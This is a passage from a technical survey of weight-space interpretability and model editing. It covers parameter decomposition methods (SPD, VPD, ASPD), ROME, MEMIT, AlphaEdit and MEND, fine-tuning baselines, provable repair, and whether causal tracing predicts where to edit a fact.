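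Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from 2025, used parts as large as the whole network, so 1,000 parts took up 1,000 times as much memory as the network. For each example, it kept only the parts with the highest attributions. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from later that year, made the parts much smaller by writing each weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part uᵢvᵢᵀ has rank one and, like the components in the K-FAC edit, reads the input along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ. SPD also trains a second network to estimate how necessary each part is for a given input, as a number gᵢ between 0 and 1. It then runs the model with each part at a random strength between gᵢ and 1, so a part with gᵢ = 1 stays fully on and a part with gᵢ = 0 can take any strength in that range. Training keeps the output close to the original model's while making the gᵢ as small as possible.

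Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active parts. Two parts in the first MLP layer were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods", and suppressing them greatly reduced the probability of the correct sport. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had affected the association only from name to sport.

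### Removing parts in any combination

VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire published in April 2026, uses a stricter removal test. It tries random strengths for the supposedly unneeded parts, and also uses gradient ascent to find the strengths that change the output most. Suppose part A raises a score by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method that only removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together could discard both. But removing only one shifts the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as needed.

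This requirement also discourages feature splitting. If a decomposition replaced one general mechanism with a separate copy for each city, and marked only the "Bonn" copy as needed for a sentence about Bonn, an adversary could switch the other copies on, and the copies' combined output would be far too large. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of slots for parts. VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 slots each time.

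A further penalty discourages parts that combine several functions. If a part is fully needed at n positions in a batch of text, its penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). One part needed at 200 positions has a penalty of about 1,530 on this scale, while two parts needed at 100 positions each have a combined penalty of about 1,332. Splitting a part therefore lowers the penalty if its halves are needed at different positions, but not if they are always needed together.

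In the four-layer model of 67 million weights, VPD had 38,912 slots for parts across 24 matrices. Of these, 9,972 held live parts, and an average token position needed 205 of them. VPD can use more parts than a matrix has rows or columns, which may be necessary if the weights work on features in superposition. However, the 24 matrices can hold up to 18,432 independent rank-one parts, so the total number of live parts alone is not evidence of superposition.

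The decomposed model had a loss of 2.72 with all its parts on and 2.94 with only the parts needed for each input, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the parts needed for a given input leave out much of what the model learned. Removing unneeded parts did more damage when an adversary chose what to remove. The table shows the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the original's as the adversary took more steps.

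| Adversarial steps | Divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how robust a decomposition needs to be, but they suggest aiming for robustness to the removals that somebody might actually make. Complete robustness may be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from many inactive mechanisms into a large one. This means a part marked as unneeded on some input is only probably safe to change in a repair.

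The parts are often interpretable. One way to check is to show a language model several texts that activate a part, plus one that does not, and ask it to pick the odd one out. On this test, VPD's parts did about as well as standard transcoder features once the researchers excluded very weak activations. In attention layers, the parts usually spanned several heads. For example, one query part and one key part together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Patching heads one at a time would break this mechanism into pieces.

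Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes an angle bracket, and found that a lenient removal test can give the wrong answer. The original model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, which fell to 0.015 when they removed a set of attention parts from the second of its four layers. In their graph of the mechanism, with all unneeded parts off, the same removal left the probability at almost 1, so the attention parts appeared not to matter. When an adversary instead set the strengths of the unneeded parts, the probability fell to 0.021 after the removal, close to the original model's 0.015.

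### An edit by hand

If each part reads one direction and writes another, replacing a part's write direction should change what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", making a surprised face, without changing its predictions elsewhere. Changing what follows every colon would not work, because most colons are not part of an emoticon.

They found six parts in an MLP matrix in the third layer that were active on the first character of emoticons and barely active elsewhere. They picked one, with write direction u and read direction v, and changed the matrix to

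W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

where ô is the direction, scaled to length 1, that raises the model's score for "o". The part used to write (v·x)u for an input x, and it now writes −α(v·x)ô. The minus sign is there because v·x is negative on emoticons. If v·x is −2 and α is 3, for instance, the part now writes 6ô, which strongly favours "o".

The edit worked, and the researchers compared it with fine-tuning. They trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. The training rewarded "o" after the first character of an emoticon and penalised changes to the model's other predictions in the example. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on general text. For a given probability of "o", LoRA with 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit on both measures. LoRA with 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near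 the emoticons, where it had been trained to avoid them, but larger ones on general text.

The hand edit worked less well than fine-tuning when there were plenty of training examples. The researchers call this case cherry-picked, since they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have parts that dealt only with them. But this was the first editing method they tried, and it needed no training examples once they had the decomposition. The LoRA adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the emoticon part to select the training examples. A readable part may therefore help with a repair even if fine-tuning makes the change.

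### Smaller targets and larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, and most repairs concern only a small part of its behaviour. A follow-up paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026), decomposes only the mechanisms a model uses on a chosen set of inputs. The method trains on those inputs and ordinary text at the same time. The model has to process the chosen inputs with a few rank-one parts, while a single catch-all part handles everything else.

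Training the decomposition requires ordinary text as well as the target inputs. A decomposition trained only on the target inputs reproduced the outputs correctly, but removing its parts badly disrupted the model's predictions on other text. Activations vary in only a few directions on a narrow set of inputs, so training on them doesn't determine what a part does in other directions.

Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model on two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". They found 248 parts, some specific to one line and some shared. Removing the specific parts erased the completions with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of parts, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Most predictions on general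 text barely changed, including those where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for some other reason. The swap is better evidence than the removal because the decomposition was not trained to make such swaps work. The researchers acknowledge that this is still an easy case, since the two associations are short, memorised sequences tied to specific tokens. Another concern is that the decomposition could find one copy of a redundant mechanism and leave another in the catch-all part.

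Cao, Pruinelli and Thai moved to larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) by tying the weights to activations. Their method, ASPD, uses one sparse code both to rebuild the activations, as an autoencoder does, and to determine which rank-one parts of a weight matrix are on. The parts have to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal does not have to pass through all the later layers.

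ASPD's developers tested one matrix in each of three models. In the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20, ASPD scored 0.57 on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B and VPD scored 0.22. They also removed the parts most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured the ratio of the change in that feature to the change in the others. This ratio was 6.7 times as high as when removing random parts for ASPD, and 0.9 times as high for VPD. Even for ASPD, though, the ratio was only 0.053, so the edit was far from selective. The comparison is also limited because the developers were testing a rival method, and VPD was designed to decompose whole networks rather than single matrices.

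ASPD is easier to scale partly because Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, and the transcoder did nearly as well as ASPD or better on several measures. The division between splitting activations and splitting weights is therefore less sharp than it first appears, and ASPD's parts may be open to feature splitting, which VPD's stricter test was meant to prevent.

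### Whether there is one right explanation

All these methods assume that a network has a definite explanation to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation, a property called identifiability. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

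A network could compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". These methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps. To test whether a network follows a given algorithm, researchers change the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm, patch the corresponding activations in the network, and check whether the network's output still matches the algorithm's.

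Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. When the researchers started from subnetworks instead, they found many that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid interpretations for a single subnetwork. Two explanations of the same error may therefore point to different weights to repair.

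One reply to this objection is that explanations ought to differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a network must have more than one interpretation, because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction. In the extreme case, a circuit is a faithful but useless interpretation of itself. This is true but does not fully answer the objection, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same goal and the same way of simplifying.

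Another reply is to make the criteria stricter. VPD's removal test rules out some false explanations, such as one that gives every training example its own part, and ASPD uses activations to narrow the choice further. So far, the stricter criteria have not produced a unique answer. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when VPD decomposed the same four-layer model twice from different random starting points, the average similarity between each part's direction and its closest match was 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Their targeted decomposition of the two Python lines was much more consistent, especially in the read directions, which may be because there are fewer good ways to explain two lines of code than a whole model.

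Méloux and colleagues also consider giving up uniqueness and asking only that an explanation predict behaviour or allow someone to control it. This suits repair fairly well, since if two explanations of "Bonn" recommend different edits, both edits can be made and tested. If both work and leave other behaviour unchanged, it hardly matters which explanation was right. But the explanations may still imply different behaviour on untested inputs, which are nearly all the inputs a large model could receive.

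## Rewriting a single association in the weights

Changing "Bonn" to "Berlin" does not require explaining the whole model. The best-known editing methods treat one matrix in one MLP layer as a lookup table. They compute a change that gives one entry a new value and disturbs the others as little as possible.

### An MLP matrix as a lookup table

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edit W, the second matrix of an MLP layer. They treat the neuron activations that W multiplies as a key k and the output Wk as the value stored under that key. If all the keys were perpendicular, they could change one value without changing the others. Real keys overlap, so changing the value for one key usually changes the values for others too.

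Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), edits a single layer, which they chose by causal tracing. It has three steps.

1. Find the key. Run the model on texts that end with the subject, such as "the German parliament", and record the neuron values at the subject's last token. Average them over about 50 short random openings, so that k does not depend on one context.
2. Find the new value. Keep the weights fixed and replace the layer's output at that token with an adjustable vector z. Use gradient descent on z to make "Berlin" a likely completion of the prompt, while keeping the model's predictions after "The German parliament is a" close to the original ones. The final z is the new value v.
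3. Change W so that it returns v for k.

Many changes to W would satisfy step 3, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the stored keys least. Let Δ be the change and kᵢ the stored keys. The aim is to minimise the average of ‖Δkᵢ‖² subject to (W + Δ)k = v. This average equals the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, where C is the average of kᵢkᵢᵀ. The constraint has one equation for each component of the output, so its Lagrange multipliers form a vector L. Setting the derivative of half the average equal to the constraint term gives ΔC = Lkᵀ, and since C is symmetric,

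new W = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Requiring that the new matrix return v for k then determines L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. Meng and colleagues estimate C once from a sample of Wikipedia text and reuse it for every edit to the layer. C is the same matrix as the factor A in K-FAC, so ROME uses one of K-FAC's two factors and omits the one that measures sensitivity at the layer's output.

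### A worked edit

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and C = diag(4, 1). The average square of the stored keys is then 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The edit should make the key k = (1, 1) return v = (1, 3).

- C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1.25.
- v − Wk = (0, 2), so L = (0, 1.6).
- L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]], so the new W is [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]].

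The new matrix returns (1, 3) for k, as required. For the common key (1, 0), it returns (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), a shift of 0.4. If we replace C with the identity, the update is [[0, 0], [1, 1]] and the output for the common key shifts by 1.

A projection can also protect the common key completely. Let P be the projection that removes the direction (1, 0), so Pk = (0, 1). Using Pk in place of C⁻¹k gives the update [[0, 0], [0, 2]]. The key (1, 1) still returns (1, 3), and the output for the common key does not change.

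The table shows how much each of the three updates changes the second component of the output, since the first component never changes. The last row stands for a rephrased question whose key lies somewhat closer to the common direction.

| Key | Without C | With C (ROME) | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), the edited fact | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0), common | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0, 1), rare | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
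| (1, 0.5), rephrasing | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |

Protecting the common key moves the side effects to the rare one. ROME's update has the lowest average squared disturbance over the stored keys, at 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2, compared with 5 without C and 4 with the projection. But the average can be low even when the update seriously damages keys that seldom occur in the Wikipedia sample, and obscure facts may well have such keys.

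The protection can also make the edit carry over less well to rephrasings. The rephrasing should shift by 2, but it shifts by 1.2 with ROME and only 1 with the projection. A rephrasing closer to the rare direction would shift more. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which studies same-subject edits, also criticises the direct use of C⁻¹.

### When the protected keys fill the space

The projection in the worked edit is the idea behind *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). *AlphaEdit* estimates the protected keys from about 100,000 Wikipedia facts, finds the directions those keys do not use (the null space), and restricts the update to those directions. In theory, the matrix then returns exactly the same value as before for every protected key, however large the update.

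The published formula also penalises the size of the update. For a single edit with penalty weight λ, the output moves only a fraction ‖Pk‖²/(‖Pk‖² + λ) of the way to its target. In the worked example, ‖Pk‖² is 1, so with λ = 1 the output for k moves halfway to its target, to (1, 2).

The null space contains nonzero vectors only if the protected keys leave some directions unused. In the worked example, C has eigenvalues 4 and 1, so the stored keys use both directions and the exact null space contains only zero. The projection worked because we chose to treat the direction with eigenvalue 1 as free. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that the exact null space typically contains only zero in real models too. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free. The protected keys use those directions slightly, so each edit changes the protected outputs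 a little. Across 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, Liu, Liu and Li found that these changes accumulated and often exceeded those from methods without a projection.

A lower threshold protects more directions but leaves fewer for the edit. If k lies entirely within the protected directions, then Pk = 0 and no permitted update can change its output. If k lies nearly within them, the update has to be very large. For example, suppose the key to be edited is (1, 0.1) and its output should still change by (0, 2). Only the 0.1 remains after the projection, so the free entry of W has to change by 20, which also changes the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 20. If large updates are penalized, the edited key's output changes by less than intended. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that edits weaken in this way when keys overlap heavily with the protected directions.

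Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the projection contributes in *FisherEdit*. On one layer of Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold, so the projection left almost every possible update unchanged. Switching it off had little effect on the edits' success or side effects, but raising the penalty weight from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved both. Lowering the threshold to protect more directions reduced side effects, but the edits succeeded much less often and carried over less well to rephrasings.

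There is fairly strong evidence that AlphaEdit works mainly by keeping updates small. Yang and colleagues replace AlphaEdit's projection with a penalty on changing each weight, proportional to that weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In their main test on Llama-3-8B, the penalty scored slightly higher than AlphaEdit, with 90.9% versus 90.2% on rephrasings and 75.7% versus 73.3% on unrelated facts. The choice of what to protect therefore seems to matter less than the theory suggests, at least on that model.

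The lookup-table view also depends on the model's design. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original edit success rates. On Qwen2.5-3B, a newer model, 99.8% of edits succeeded, but on Gemma-2-2B only 45% did. They suggest this is because Gemma 2 normalises the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the stream. The method assumes that a change in Wk reaches the stream unaltered, but the normalisation rescales it.

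### Which inputs the edit affects

ROME's update has the form L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. For any key k′, it adds L multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ to the output. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) calls C⁻¹k the address, since it determines which inputs the edit affects, and L the write, since it determines what the edit adds.

The key comes from the subject alone. Questions about where the German parliament sits and how many members it has produce similar keys at the word "parliament", so the edit adds much the same vector for both. The value v has to change the answer to the first question without changing the answer to the second. Only the term that preserves predictions after "The German parliament is a" encourages this, and it doesn't test any particular fact.

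Meng and colleagues report one case in which an edit spread sensibly to related text. They edited GPT-2 XL to state that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in the same field as before. The new statements about Curie are false but consistent with the inserted fact. Some other methods either failed when the prompt was rephrased or also moved Millikan into medicine.

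The edit also works in only one direction because it applies to a single key. Editing the key for "the German parliament" does not change what the model retrieves for "Berlin", so a question about which institution sits in Berlin needs a separate edit. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sentence's influence depends on word order, which suggests that a model learns the two directions from different sentences.

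To make the address more selective, Li and colleagues train it separately. Their training data includes rephrasings of the request, which should activate the edit, and questions about other properties of the same subject, which should not. The output of the layer becomes

Wh + Ug(h)

where h is the layer's input to W, the columns of U are the writes, and g(h) contains one number between 0 and 1 for each edit. That number is zero unless h matches the edit's address closely enough. This adds a component to the layer instead of changing W itself, so the storage grows with the number of edits.

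The learned addresses separated relevant from irrelevant questions far better than raw activations did. Across three models and three datasets, at least 95% of the edits succeeded and at least 98% of unrelated answers stayed the same. But the models gave the new answer to only 22% to 47% of rephrasings. On one model, the average gate value was 0.86 for the original requests and 0.06 for rephrasings, so most rephrasings did not activate the edit. The addresses were too narrow, which is safer than too broad, but a user who words the question differently often still gets "Bonn".

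### Editing many facts together

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues extended it to thousands of facts in a later method called MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer). Put the keys of all the new facts side by side as the columns of a matrix K₁ and their wanted values in V₁. MEMIT minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + μ · average of ‖Δkᵢ‖²

where the kᵢ are again the stored keys and μ sets how much weight they get. The solution is

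Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + μC)⁻¹

Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force each new fact to fit exactly. In the worked example, with one fact and μ = 1, the output moves 56% of the way to its target, so k returns (1, 2.11). *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that ROME and AlphaEdit are limiting cases of MEMIT's objective. Putting ever more weight on the new facts gives ROME's exact fit, and putting ever more weight on the stored keys confines the update to their null space, as in AlphaEdit.

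Solving for all the facts together also compensates for overlaps among the new keys, since an edit to one subject changes the value for any other subject with a similar key. Applying the same edits one after another gives a different matrix and, over thousands of edits, much worse results.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several consecutive layers, for example layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B. It first finds what the residual stream should be after the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the change needed to reach that target, the second a quarter of what is left, and so on until the last supplies the rest. Each matrix changes less than it would if it stored the new facts alone, but anyone who later wants to inspect or undo an edit has to check five matrices.

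### Learning to turn a gradient into an edit

The worked edit without C is also a single gradient step on the loss ½‖Wk − v‖². The gradient with respect to W is (Wk − v)kᵀ, which is [[0, 0], [−2, −2]] in the example, so a step of size ½ adds the same update, [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. ROME therefore amounts to a gradient step in which (C⁻¹k)ᵀ replaces the factor kᵀ, with the step size chosen to reach the target.

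The gradient for one token of an ordinary training example has the same structure. It is the outer product δuᵀ, where u is the matrix's input and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. K-FAC also uses this structure. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the two vectors contain 24,576 numbers in total, while the full gradient contains about 151 million.

For each token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this to learn an editing rule. A small second network takes u and δ and returns modified vectors ũ and δ̃. The edit to the matrix is a multiple of δ̃ũᵀ, summed over the tokens of the example. Mapping one full gradient to another would be impractical,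 because for a matrix with 151 million entries the second network would need 151 million inputs and as many outputs.

Training the second network requires a collection of sample edits. For each one, the training procedure computes the gradient, applies the edit, and measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to rephrasings and how much its predictions have changed on unrelated text. Backpropagation through the edit then adjusts the second network to do better on both. MEND learns from examples how to change both vectors, whereas ROME uses a formula to decide which directions to protect. Once trained, MEND makes edits quickly, but it needs a new training run for each model and can fail on kinds of edits its training did not cover.

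Meng and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 XL using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. They started each edit from the original model. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model gives some other answer. The last column shows how often the edit leaves the old answer in place for similar subjects, for which it is correct.

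| Method | Edited prompt | Rephrasings | Similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Training MEND on the same kind of false facts raised its score on rephrasings to 97.0%, but the model then kept its answer for only 5.5% of similar subjects. ROME did best overall, although human readers found text from the model it edited somewhat less fluent than text from the model fine-tuned with a limit on weight changes. Meng and colleagues designed both ROME and the dataset used to test it, and they intended ROME mainly as a way to study how models store facts.

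### Fine-tuning as an editing method

The fine-tuning baselines in that comparison trained one layer on a single statement of the new fact. Such training does nothing to preserve the model's answers about similar subjects, so the poor score in the last column isn't surprising. Later research suggests that much of these baselines' weakness comes from how people set them up.

LocFT-BF shuffles all the facts together and goes through them several times, as ordinary training does, and updates only one carefully chosen matrix. Earlier baselines for editing many facts often trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts could overwrite earlier ones. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) tested LocFT-BF with 3,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B. The model learned 99.8% of the new answers with LocFT-BF, compared with 80.3% with AlphaEdit, 15.4% with ROME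 and about 1% with two older forms of fine-tuning.

This comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, because LocFT-BF had all the facts at once while ROME had to add them one at a time. LocFT-BF preserved only 1.9% of unrelated answers on CounterFact, though it preserved 51% on a question-answering dataset, more than AlphaEdit did. Well-tuned fine-tuning is a much stronger way to insert facts than the early comparisons suggested, but it can still change many unrelated answers.

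Jeong and colleagues trace part of this damage to the usual training loss, −log p for the new answer. This loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training continues to push after the answer is already likely. The loss also doesn't constrain how the remaining probability is divided. KLOD makes three changes:

- It stops pushing once the new answer reaches a chosen probability, 0.85 in the main tests.
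- It penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other answers.
- It penalises changes in the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

Suppose a model gives "Bonn" a probability of 0.60, "Berlin" 0.20, "Munich" 0.15 and "Hamburg" 0.05. If KLOD raises "Berlin" to 0.85 and exactly preserves the ratios among the other three, "Bonn" falls to about 0.11, "Munich" to 0.03 and "Hamburg" to 0.01. The wrong answer, "Bonn", stays in second place, which may be undesirable if the aim is to remove it permanently.

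On Llama-3-8B, KLOD raised the share of unrelated CounterFact answers preserved from 1.9% to 44.8%, and the model still learned 99.7% of the new answers. However, accuracy on rephrasings fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, both measures improved. The tests supplied the correct earlier tokens of each answer when scoring the later ones, which can make editing look more successful than it would be in normal use.

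ROME's advantage over simple fine-tuning is well supported for a single fact. But there is now little reason to assume that computing the weight update with a formula will insert many corrections at once more reliably than careful training.

### Repairs with a guarantee

ROME guarantees that W returns v for the averaged key k, but the model may still not answer "Berlin" to a particular prompt, because the key in a real prompt differs from the average and the later layers are not linear. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) computes changes that are certain to give the required output on a chosen set of inputs.

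Their method is easiest to explain for networks with ReLUs, which are piecewise linear. Once we know which ReLUs are on for an input, the rest of the computation is linear, so the output is a linear function of the weights in any one layer. The difficulty is that changing those weights may switch later ReLUs on or off. For example, take the network

y = 2·ReLU(wx) − ReLU(wx − 3)

with w = 1 and x = 2. The first ReLU is on and the second is off, so y = 4. Suppose we need y to be at least 8. With the same ReLUs on and off, y = 4w, which suggests w = 2. But then wx = 4, the second ReLU switches on, and y is only 7.

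Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by running two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The other has the repaired weights and computes the output using the first copy's on-off pattern. In the example, the first copy keeps the second ReLU off, so w = 2 gives y = 8 as intended.

In this two-copy network, the gradient estimate for a change Δ to one layer is exact for a change of any size. If sⱼ(x) is the original score of answer j on input x, and Gⱼ(x) is its gradient with respect to the layer's weights, the new score is

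sⱼ(x) + Gⱼ(x)·Δ

A requirement such as "Berlin must score at least 0.1 more than Bonn on this prompt" is therefore a linear inequality in Δ. If the size of Δ is measured as the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them, finding the smallest Δ that satisfies a list of such inequalities is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. A solver either finds the smallest Δ or proves that no change to that layer can meet all the requirements.

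The guarantee can also cover infinitely many inputs. The original ReLUs divide the input space into regions, and within each region the output is linear in the input. If the requirement is linear and holds at every corner of a bounded region, it holds everywhere inside. The method therefore lists the corners of every region that overlaps the chosen set of inputs and adds inequalities for each corner.

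The main limit on this approach is the number of regions, which can grow extremely fast with the dimension of the input set. Listing them is feasible along a line or across a plane, but not throughout the space of all images. The linear program also becomes large. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix gives 151 million unknowns. Requiring "Berlin" to score higher than every other token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 50,000 inequalities for a single prompt, which could involve 7.5 trillion coefficients. Requiring it to score higher than only "Bonn" takes one inequality and far less computation, but "Munich" could then score highest.

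Later methods relax some of these limits. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and colleagues, 2023) does not need the second copy and can change several layers. It adjusts the network so that the inputs under repair all fall on one linear piece, so it does not have to list the regions separately. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, use linear bounds on the network's output instead of exact regions. They applied this to image classifiers and to a sentiment classifier based on BERT, an early transformer. Because the bounds are approximate, such a method may make a larger change than necessary or miss a repair that exists.

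For the "Bonn" error, the harder problem is specifying which inputs the repair must cover. A set of images can be defined as a region around one picture, such as every version of it within a certain range of brightness. The rephrasings of a question about the German parliament do not form such a region, and nobody can list them all. A provable repair could guarantee the answer "Berlin" on a thousand chosen prompts, but not on rephrasings outside that set. Keeping Δ small makes damage to other answers less likely but does not rule it out.

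## Whether locating an error tells you where to repair it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits, assuming that a fact should be changed where the model stores it. However, an edit to a language model often works just as well at a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored.

### How causal tracing locates a fact

Suppose a model completes "The German parliament sits in the city of" with "Bonn". Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, damages the model's information about the subject, "The German parliament", then tests which activations are enough to bring back the answer "Bonn".

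1. Run the model normally and store every activation. Say "Bonn" has a probability of 0.9.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The German parliament". The model now has little idea what the sentence is about, and the probability falls to 0.1.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the activation at one layer and one token to its stored value. If the probability rises to 0.5, that activation has a tracing effect of 0.4, or half of what the noise removed.
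4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and token.

Restoring a single MLP layer usually has little effect, so researchers restore several adjacent ones together.

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

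The finding about position has held up well in other kinds of language model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same site, at the subject's last token in the early-to-middle layers, in all four models it traced. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also found it in Mamba, which is not a transformer. But no component of Mamba had a strong effect only at that site, so tracing alone did not show which weights to edit.

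Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. On average, edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and they took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Tracing and editing results can agree on average even if tracing is useless for any particular fact. Suppose tracing identifies different layers for different facts, scattered around layer 10, while layer 10 is the best place to edit every fact. Both average curves then peak near layer 10, but the layer identified by tracing a fact gives no information about where to edit it.

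Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two for individual facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was largest outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. They applied ROME at nine layers and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For instance, raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

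If edits worked best where the model stored the fact, a larger tracing effect at a layer would predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for the model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

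These percentages overstate the case somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than the failure of edits at the last layer, and tracing had almost no variation left to explain. Scores on rephrased prompts are a better test because they varied more. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in these scores, and adding tracing raised this to only 30.3%, even though the layer had left most of it unexplained.

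Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added only 0.2 percentage points. This addresses the objection that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. They also got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

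They then tested whether tracing might suit some other kind of edit, using five editing tasks and four methods: ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance, in percentage points, that tracing provided for any of the four methods.

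| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% on average. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing but has little practical use. The erasure result is more surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help most with removing it.

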